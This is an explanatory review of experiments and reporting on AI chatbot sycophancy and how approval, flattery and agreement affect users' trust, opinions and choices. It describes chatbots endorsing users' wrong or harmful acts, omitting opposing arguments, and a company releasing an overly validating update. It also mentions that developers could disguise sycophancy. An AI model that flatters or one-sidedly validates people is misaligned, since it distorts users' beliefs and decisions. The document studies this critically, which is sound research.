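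The comments can only illustrate this explanation, because Sun and Wang don't say how many people made each kind of comment, and they wrote the "yes man" agent's instructions to be obvious. Some participants liked an agent that was friendly without giving way. A 69-year-old man described his as warm and personable, and said its valid points had "pleasantly countered" his own.

A chatbot that visibly changes its position can reduce users' trust even if it doesn't praise them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or stayed balanced. One participant who talked to the opposing chatbot thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Its sudden agreement was conspicuous because it was meant to disagree. People have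 much less to notice when an agent starts with a balanced view and drifts towards theirs.

### Did the agents change people's opinions?

Sun and Wang measured participants' attitudes to driverless cars before and after the conversation. They classed 67.9% and 72.9% of people in the two adaptive groups as having had their opinion reinforced, compared with 60.4% and 57.1% in the two balanced groups. That is about 70% of the adaptive groups combined and 59% of the balanced groups combined. A gap that large would arise about 7% of the time if stance had no effect.

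"Reinforced" is a misleading label because it includes people whose opinions did not change, so an adaptive agent could score well on this measure without changing anyone's opinion. The average change in attitude did not differ significantly by stance (p = 0.51) or demeanor (p = 0.72), and most people's attitudes changed by no more than one point on a seven-point scale. Sessions averaged about six minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of months of agreement.

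A much larger experiment suggests that people can trust an agreeable chatbot more while being influenced by it less. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss proposals on subjects such as space exploration and taxes on the rich with a version of GPT-5 that was randomly assigned to argue for or against them. People found the chatbot more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further towards its position when it disagreed. Part of that movement may be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, whoever they talk to in between.

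### Is it the opinion or the manner?

Eder and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, so their experiment can usefully be compared with Sun and Wang's. They gave half the participants an extroverted chatbot and half an introverted one. Participants found the extroverted chatbot warmer (3.42 against 3.03 out of 5) but trusted the two about equally (3.42 and 3.37). Trust was more closely related to participants' own opinions. Supporters of a proposal trusted a chatbot more if it argued for the proposal, and opponents trusted it more if it argued against. The correlations between the strength of people's opinions and their trust were 0.29 and 0.24.

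This is better evidence than Sun and Wang's that agreement can raise trust, partly because the sample was more than four times larger. But it doesn't show how people react to sycophancy. The chatbot's position was fixed in advance and matched the user's only by chance, so people had no reason to suspect that it was trying to please them. An extroverted manner also differs from a complimentary one, since a chatbot can be outgoing without praising anybody.

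The studies also differ on whether agreement builds trust or disagreement damages it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a study of 83 people, trust averaged 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the supportive one and 4.56 for the opposing one, which was significantly lower than both of the others. People didn't trust the supportive chatbot more than the balanced one, so in this experiment the difference came from their dislike of being opposed. That fits the idea of reactance, as long as a balanced chatbot doesn't feel like an opponent.

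Whether a balanced agent irritates users may depend on how it presents the other side. Sun and Wang's balanced agents had to give both pros and cons whatever the user said, so in practice they answered every argument from a committed user with an objection. Some people would take that as opposition. A balanced agent that set out both sides once and then helped the user think them through might have irritated users less.

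Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in policy discussions. The version of the model that put accuracy before agreement scored lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, although they had instructed it to be respectful. The most sycophantic version scored 4.47. People did not trust either of the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already sided with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on three standard tests, so there may have been little trust left to gain by making it agree more. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both agreement and tone, so it is unclear whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

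### Enthusiasm, flattery and uncritical agreement

Sun and Wang's complimentary demeanor combines enthusiasm and praise, but a questionnaire published in March 2026 separates the two. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* to measure sycophancy in conversations about personal problems and moral dilemmas, where nobody can compare a chatbot's answers with the truth. They began with 30 statements drawn from dictionary definitions and earlier research. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated how well each statement described the chatbot. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to rate alike, and kept eight statements in three groups, or facets.

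Uncritical agreement is supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning their assumptions. Obsequiousness is excessive flattery and eagerness to win the user's favor. Excitement is enthusiasm about the conversation. Rehani and colleagues also asked participants in their second and third studies (291 and 295 people) how much they trusted the chatbot.

The middle column of the table gives each facet's correlation with trust in the two studies, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The facets overlap, and people who found a chatbot obsequious usually found it uncritical too. The last column therefore uses the published correlations to estimate how each facet relates to trust when the other two stay the same.

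| Facet | Correlation with trust | With the other facets held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.20 and 0.14 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.49 and −0.53 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.37 |

Uncritical agreement on its own has almost no relationship with trust. But among chatbots that seemed equally flattering and enthusiastic, people trusted the more agreeable ones slightly more. Agreement often comes with flattery, which people distrust, and this seems to hide agreement's weak positive relationship with trust. Similarly, in Sun and Wang's study, adapting looked better without compliments.

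The facets also help explain why a complimentary demeanor seemed to both help and harm trust in their experiment. Enthusiasm is associated with more trust and may have given people a sense of human contact, while flattery is associated with less trust and may have made them doubt the agent's sincerity. If so, a developer who wants a chatbot to seem pleasant and sincere would do better to keep the enthusiasm and cut the flattery. A developer could also hide sycophancy this way, by removing the flattery that alerts people to it and keeping the agreement. An overall sycophancy score would not show these opposite associations, since its correlation with trust was only −0.08 in one study and −0.11 in the other.

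These correlations don't establish causes. Flattery may reduce trust, but people who already distrust a chatbot may also be quicker to read its politeness as flattery. Poor advice could produce both reactions, and people did rate the information from obsequious chatbots as worse (correlations of −0.27 and −0.33). Rehani and colleagues used chatbots instructed to be either highly sycophantic or challenging, but the two kinds differed on all three facets at once. To isolate the effect of flattery, experimenters would need to add it to a reply without changing the advice, the enthusiasm or the amount of agreement. Rehani and colleagues suggest experiments along these lines.

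The scale can't test Sun and Wang's explanation about authenticity either. The original 30 statements included some about sincerity and naturalness, but the researchers dropped them because the answers caused statistical problems and weren't consistently related to the rest. This casts some doubt on whether people judge a chatbot's authenticity consistently, as that explanation requires.

Participants were also reading other people's conversations. When a chatbot calls a stranger's plan brilliant, a reader can see that the praise is excessive, but the person who made the plan may well think it is deserved. The negative correlation between obsequiousness and trust could therefore be weaker or absent among people the chatbot is flattering.

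## Why do people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side in a conflict?

People who discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot trust it more if it says they were right than if it says they were wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants who were told they were right also became more convinced of it and less willing to make amends. But the comparison replies all told users they were wrong, so the experiments can't show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. Other experiments that included a neutral chatbot suggest that both happen.

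### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, a form of social sycophancy. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on forums or in advice columns. Among replies that took a clear position, the models approved about 87% of the time and the human advisers 39%, so the models approved more than twice as often. The researchers report this gap as 48%, but it is 48 percentage points.

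That comparison leaves out most of the replies because they didn't take a clear position. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that it excluded 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and just over two-thirds of the human advisers' replies. When they also counted implicit approval, such as answering a question without challenging the plan behind it, the models still approved more often than people did.

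The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. These replies all counted as approval, whether they came from a bias towards the user or from poor moral judgement. When given statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

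### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Two of the experiments used written scenarios. In the style experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts from the forum. One writer had told relatives about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering in his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. His brother's wife found out and cried for the rest of Christmas. Forum readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Half read a reply in which GPT-4o took the writer's side, and half read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the forum readers' criticism. The researchers also varied whether the reply was machine-like or warm and informal.

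In the source experiment, 801 people read the machine-like replies. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

In the last experiment, a live chat, the researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed the model to regard the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants and "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the rest. They instructed both versions to be polite and empathetic.

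Participants then rated their performance trust and moral trust in the adviser from 0 to 7. Performance trust was how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous they found the adviser. Moral trust covered qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. They answered the other questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after approving replies than after disapproving ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

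| Rating | Style experiment (machine-like replies) | Source experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
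| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The chatbot's approval raised performance trust by 6% in the style experiment and 8% in the live chat. It raised moral trust by 6% in the style experiment and 9% in the live chat, and intention to return by 13% in both. In the live chat, people who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

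The gain in trust was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations in the live chat, estimated from the published intervals. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the approving chatbot would report more trust about 58% of the time. The effect on how much people felt they were in the right was about twice as large.

In the two scenario experiments, the extra trust looks misplaced, because people trusted the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict more. For the live chat, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, and each chatbot's verdict was set before the user told the story. Neither verdict was evidence of who was right, so a well-calibrated user would have given little weight to either.

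### Why would approval earn trust?

One explanation is that people like to think of themselves as decent, and it feels good when a chatbot confirms this without asking them to change. Some of that good feeling may carry over to their opinion of the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them.

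They also suggest that users mistake approval for objectivity. Someone who already believes they behaved well will expect a fair judge to agree, so agreement can look like fairness. Participants didn't notice that the approving chatbot was partial, but their comments in the preprint give no sign that approval made it seem more objective. They described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" in 7% of written reflections on the approving version and 8% of those on the disapproving one.

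In the source experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. It increased their feeling of being in the right by an extra 0.72 points and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by an extra 0.52 points. This fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't randomly assign perceived objectivity, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

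Stronger evidence comes from political discussions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

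Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though both were equally partial. The sycophantic chatbots had instructions to support whatever the user believed, and the disagreeable ones had instructions to challenge it. People seem to have judged bias largely by whether the chatbot was on their side. Perceived impartiality is close to the honesty and integrity that moral trust covers, though it isn't the same as trust.

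In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts by having some chatbots support or challenge people's views with facts and others do so without any. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed people's opinions. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's views 2.68 points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, and the ordinary chatbot didn't significantly increase extremity.

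One-sided replies may also explain why users don't notice a chatbot's bias in a personal conflict. In the live chat, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. A user who hears nothing of the other side has little to compare with the chatbot's verdict and may not realise that anything is missing.

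### Lower trust, same influence

The source experiment suggests that trust isn't what gives a sycophantic reply its influence, since lower trust didn't come with a significantly smaller effect. People who thought an AI had written the reply rated it 0.56 points lower on performance trust and 1.09 points lower on moral trust than people who thought a person had written it. The difference in moral trust was larger than the one approval made. But the supposed source had no significant effect on how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval on either.

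People usually know when they are using a chatbot, so whether a warning helps is a more practical question. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to the approving chatbot from the live chat about a real conflict. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a statement that such validation harms relationships and well-being.

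The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings reduced moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. They also made the chatbot seem less objective and people less inclined to return to it. But neither warning significantly reduced people's feeling of being in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings reduced people's feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for performance trust, but only the reduction in performance trust was statistically significant. The intervals for feeling in the right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The warnings may therefore have had a small but worthwhile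 effect that the experiment couldn't confirm.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval may influence people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't reduce. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that hearing only one side of the story may also influence them. A warning can make people doubt a chatbot's motives and distrust its verdict, but it can't supply the arguments the chatbot left out.

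### Did approval gain trust, or did disapproval lose it?

The main weakness of the three experiments is that they had no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether approval raised trust in the chatbot, disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often read neutral replies as tacit approval.

The disapproving replies were also unusually harsh. The machine-like reply to the pregnancy post called the writer's actions "poorly thought out" and said such insensitivity probably helped explain why his sister-in-law wasn't close to his family, although the post says only that she wasn't close to her own. Some participants may have trusted that reply less because it was unkind or because it misread the post. The approving chatbot in the live chat endorsed users about as often as commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, but the disapproving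 one endorsed them far less often than any of those models.

The style experiment suggests that harshness mattered. In the preprint, the regression results imply the following differences in moral trust, measured from the machine-like disapproving reply:

| | Disapproving reply | Approving reply | Gain from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine-like** | 0 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| **Warm** | +0.41 | +0.39 | −0.02 |

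When the reply was warm, people apparently gave it about as much moral trust whether it took the writer's side or disapproved. The warm disapproving reply still told the writer that he was in the wrong, but it presented this as a friend's honesty and ended with encouragement. The warm approving reply scored slightly lower than the machine-like one, as one would expect if warmth makes agreement look like flattery, but the difference is small and uncertain.

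Both versions of the paper report that style changed the effect of approval on moral trust, but they disagree on the details. The published article gives this interaction as −0.57. In the preprint, −0.57 is the interaction for intention to return, and the one for moral trust is −0.63 (−1.16 to −0.10). The discrepancy looks like a copying error. The preprint also reports a significant interaction for intention to return, but the published article does not after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Because the interval for moral trust is wide, the true gain from approval in a warm reply could be well above or below zero.

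In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels of validation, which they called critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About 1,000 people read conflicts and rated the replies. Trust and perceived competence were higher for replies in the middle of the range than for those at either end.

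The effect of approval on a curve of that shape depends on which two replies an experimenter compares. Trust rises from criticism to moderate support, then falls as support becomes effusive praise. Cheng and colleagues compared outright criticism with replies that were supportive but not gushing, so their result and Yu and Rau's can both be right. However, Yu and Rau's participants were reading prepared scenarios, and people might put up with more praise when the conflict is their own.

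In the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain, people also seemed to trust a chatbot less when it disagreed with them. The version that put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. Making the model more sycophantic did not significantly increase trust.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conversations about personal dilemmas. A second call to the model removed any validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies. In one experiment, 391 people each had a single conversation with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), esteem support (validation and recognition of the user's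 strengths, by 0.73), and giving people confidence about what to do next (by 0.39). It did not score significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (0.07).

Users therefore see benefits in approval even when the comparison group faces no disapproval, but these benefits are mostly emotional. If people don't find a sycophantic chatbot more informative than a neutral one, some of the gain in performance trust that Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from people giving lower ratings to the chatbot that condemned them.

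The researchers then followed 1,364 adults for three weeks, randomly assigning each to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support could do harm.

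Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report several measures related to trust in the three chatbots, but not ratings of trust itself. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the other two, found it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, the feeling of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, and neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Carro's participants had grown suspicious of constant agreement within three factual questions. These ratings show little sign of similar suspicion over 12 conversations about personal matters, where people had no correct answers to check the chatbot against.

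Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. A mediation analysis linked 59% of this difference to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to being in a better mood. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty didn't account for the difference. This is the best evidence that people return to an approving adviser because approval is rewarding. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign these feelings, so other causes are possible.

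People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. A further experiment with 1,099 people tested whether the chatbot might have turned users against the people they were in conflict with. After a single conversation, those who used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral one.

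That result affects how to interpret the live chat, where approval appeared to make people much surer that they were right. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. Much of the effect in the live chat may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. However, the measures differ, and someone can feel more justified in a conflict without blaming the other person more or feeling more certain of their views in general.

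The three-week study can't show whether approval keeps people using a chatbot, because the researchers paid participants to complete the sessions. About 84% of those with a chatbot finished all 12 sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Another 500 people tried all three versions and chose one to continue with, and just over half picked the sycophantic chatbot.

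## Do users prefer the most agreeable chatbot?

People tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or critical one, but there is little evidence that they want one more agreeable than the chatbots companies already offer. If agreement raises ratings and repeat use, companies have a reason to supply more of it, whether or not it serves users well. Cheng and colleagues found that people were keener to return to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict. They warn that such preferences could reward companies for sycophancy.

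### The commercial incentive

For this to happen, users must prefer more agreement, the preference must show up in a company's ratings or usage figures, and the company must choose its models by those figures. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a case where all three seem to have happened. In spring 2025, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it anyway because it did well on these measures. The company withdrew it within days, after complaints.

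HH may have differed from the other versions in more than sycophancy, since engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and intuition. We therefore can't tell from the test how much of its popularity came from flattery. However, OpenAI concluded after an inquiry that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

Companies can make a chatbot less agreeable despite commercial pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. By October, though, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users believed sycophancy was a deliberate decision to keep people using the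 product.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University, is the best test of whether users want more sycophancy than they already get. In March 2026, they gave each of 1,510 US adults ten decisions from a set of 30. These included investing money, estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and rating an economic policy. Most of the decisions affected how much participants earned.

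Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. They then made their final decision, either immediately or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each person did three or four tasks in each condition, in random order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions to be friendly and brief. The only difference was an extra sentence telling the sycophantic one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

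Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy mainly by which arguments each chatbot raised. They listed 201 arguments for and against the options. In a task that paid people to count digits in tables, for example, the good hourly pay was an argument for doing more, and boredom was an argument for doing less. A language model then read every conversation and marked the arguments the chatbot had mentioned. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points.

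Those figures are about twice the true gaps, because the regression behind them adds two differences together. One is how much more often the chatbot raised an argument for the first option when the user leaned that way, and the other is the same difference for the second option. The published coefficients imply the following average rates:

| Chatbot | Raised an argument that supported the user's leaning | Raised an argument that opposed it | Gap |
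|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 26% | 14 points |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% | 29 points |

The more sycophantic chatbot was still about twice as one-sided as the ordinary one, so the comparison between them is valid. About two-thirds of the difference came from leaving out opposing arguments, and the rest from adding supportive ones. The more sycophantic chatbot also agreed with and flattered people more in all 30 tasks.

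Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this measure, but talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made final choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap.

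A likely explanation is that people learned something from the opposing arguments the ordinary chatbot raised. Someone leaning towards an option has probably already thought of the case for it, so an argument against it is more likely to be new to them. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot seems to have reduced errors less, although the evidence for that difference is mixed. It also made people more certain of their choices.

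### Did people want the more sycophantic chatbot again?

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they would like a future conversation with the same chatbot or a different one. They knew the chatbots might differ in style, but not how. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, the answer could decide which chatbot they got later.

The table compares the effect of making the chatbot more sycophantic with the effect of using the newer model. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

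| Outcome | Average | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.067 (−0.100 to −0.034) | +0.182 (0.147 to 0.217) |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.034 (−0.063 to −0.005) | +0.120 (0.089 to 0.151) |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points (−3.1 to 0.1) | +5.3 points (3.5 to 7.1) |

People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They may also have been less willing to use it again, but that result is significant only at the 10% level. All three effects are tiny. Out of every 200 conversations, about three fewer ended with a request for the same chatbot.

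The experiment implies that a company making its chatbot twice as one-sided would have gained almost no repeat use, even at the favourable end of the interval. Switching to the newer model would have increased it much more.

The question about repeat use was a rough measure of preference, because people who asked for a different chatbot didn't know what they would get. Some may have asked out of curiosity, which would make any real preference harder to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann also didn't ask about trust. They didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so they can't say whether people would have liked one even more.

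### Choosing a chatbot for personal advice

A separate choice experiment in the three-week study of personal advice by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Its 500 participants described a personal situation and had three exchanges about it with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C. Afterwards, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they would most want to keep talking to, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random.

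The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got about 25% and 20% of the choices, though it doesn't show which got more. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore at least twice as popular as either alternative, but almost half the participants chose a less agreeable one.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. This suggests that many who preferred the sycophantic chatbot wanted a sympathetic listener and didn't think they were getting better advice.

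Different tasks could explain the conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's result. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right figure, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want to feel understood more than to reach a decision. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have treated the chatbot mainly as a source of information. When they could say in advance which tasks they wanted to discuss with it, they picked complex tasks and those with a correct answer more often, and moral ones less often.

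The studies also used different comparison chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a more sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one that already agreed with people a good deal. The neutral chatbot in the choice experiment used no validating language, so it was probably less agreeable than a typical commercial product. People's preference for the sycophantic chatbot in that experiment shows that they like some validation, but not that they want more than they usually get.

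Other experiments fit this explanation. In Rathje and colleagues' study of political conversations, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. The table compares these studies.

| Study | Subject | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and other decisions | An ordinary chatbot | Slightly lower ratings, no gain in repeat use |
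| Naveed and Fain | Policy debates | An ordinary chatbot | No significant difference in ratings |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A disagreeable chatbot | People preferred the sycophantic one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Participants' own conflicts | A disapproving chatbot | Greater intention to return |

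People preferred the sycophantic chatbot whenever the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, but they did not prefer it to an ordinary chatbot. Neither experiment on personal matters included an ordinary chatbot, so we can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the alternative offered. To do that, researchers would need to offer people both an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one for advice on a real conflict. OpenAI's test of HH came closest, since it took place among people using ChatGPT for whatever they liked, and the more sycophantic version did better. Conlon and Schwardmann's result may therefore not apply to every kind of conversation.

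### How do people rate conversations that mislead them?

Ratings from ordinary use avoid the artificial tasks but have other problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A Claude model flagged conversations that risked distorting the user's judgement. In these, the chatbot might encourage false beliefs (for instance, by confirming that someone was under surveillance), make moral judgements for the user (by declaring a partner toxic) or take over personal decisions (by writing messages for the user to send word for word).

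For each kind of risk, rated conversations flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs up more often than average. Only the first kind, distorting users' beliefs, is closely tied to sycophancy. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message is handing over a decision, but Claude needn't agree with or flatter them to write it.

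Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up was still above average when users had come to hold a false belief. These users often acted on the belief, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. The share was well below average when users had taken actions or made moral judgements at odds with their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying it hadn't sounded like them.

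The method partly explains why people seemed to mark a chatbot down once they had tried its advice. A conversation usually counted as showing a regretted action because the user said they regretted it, so someone who sent a drafted message and was pleased with it, or never mentioned it again, wouldn't have been counted. The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to attribute to the method. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to rate it badly, so a company that relies on ratings won't learn of the mistake from them.

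These ratings don't prove that users liked the conversations because of the distortion. Few people rate their conversations, and those who come looking for validation may rate any reply highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more balanced reply. Conversations with a severe risk of distorting beliefs were also rare, making up fewer than one in a thousand of the separate sample of 1.5 million.

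High user ratings may not translate directly into what training rewards either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking replies this way didn't much change how common harmful ones were. User approval alone would have suggested that training favours such replies more strongly, but the preference model didn't reliably filter them out.

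### Is there a preferred level of agreement?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. On this view, people dislike chatbots that agree too little or too much.

The experiments could be consistent with each other if each person has a preferred level of agreement and chooses whichever chatbot is closer to it. Suppose we score agreement from 0 to 100, with a neutral chatbot at 20, an ordinary one at 50 and a very sycophantic one at 80. Someone whose preferred level is 55 would choose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, because it is 25 points away instead of 35, but would choose the ordinary chatbot over the sycophantic one, because it is only 5 points away. Anyone with a preferred level between 50 and 65 would make the same two choices.

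Naveed and Fain provide a more direct test by comparing four levels of agreement in the same policy discussions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version that put accuracy before agreement and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Their adjusted figures imply that the two more sycophantic versions scored 0.17 and 0.12 points below the ordinary one, but neither difference was significant. Satisfaction therefore rose with agreement up to the ordinary version and then stayed roughly flat. That is consistent with a bliss point, beyond which more agreement lowers satisfaction, but also with people not caring about extra agreement once they have enough.

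There is less evidence that trust falls when a chatbot is more agreeable than users prefer. Naveed and Fain found no significant loss of trust in their most sycophantic version. Yu and Rau found that trust fell when support became effusive praise, but participants may have been reacting to the praise rather than to the extra agreement.

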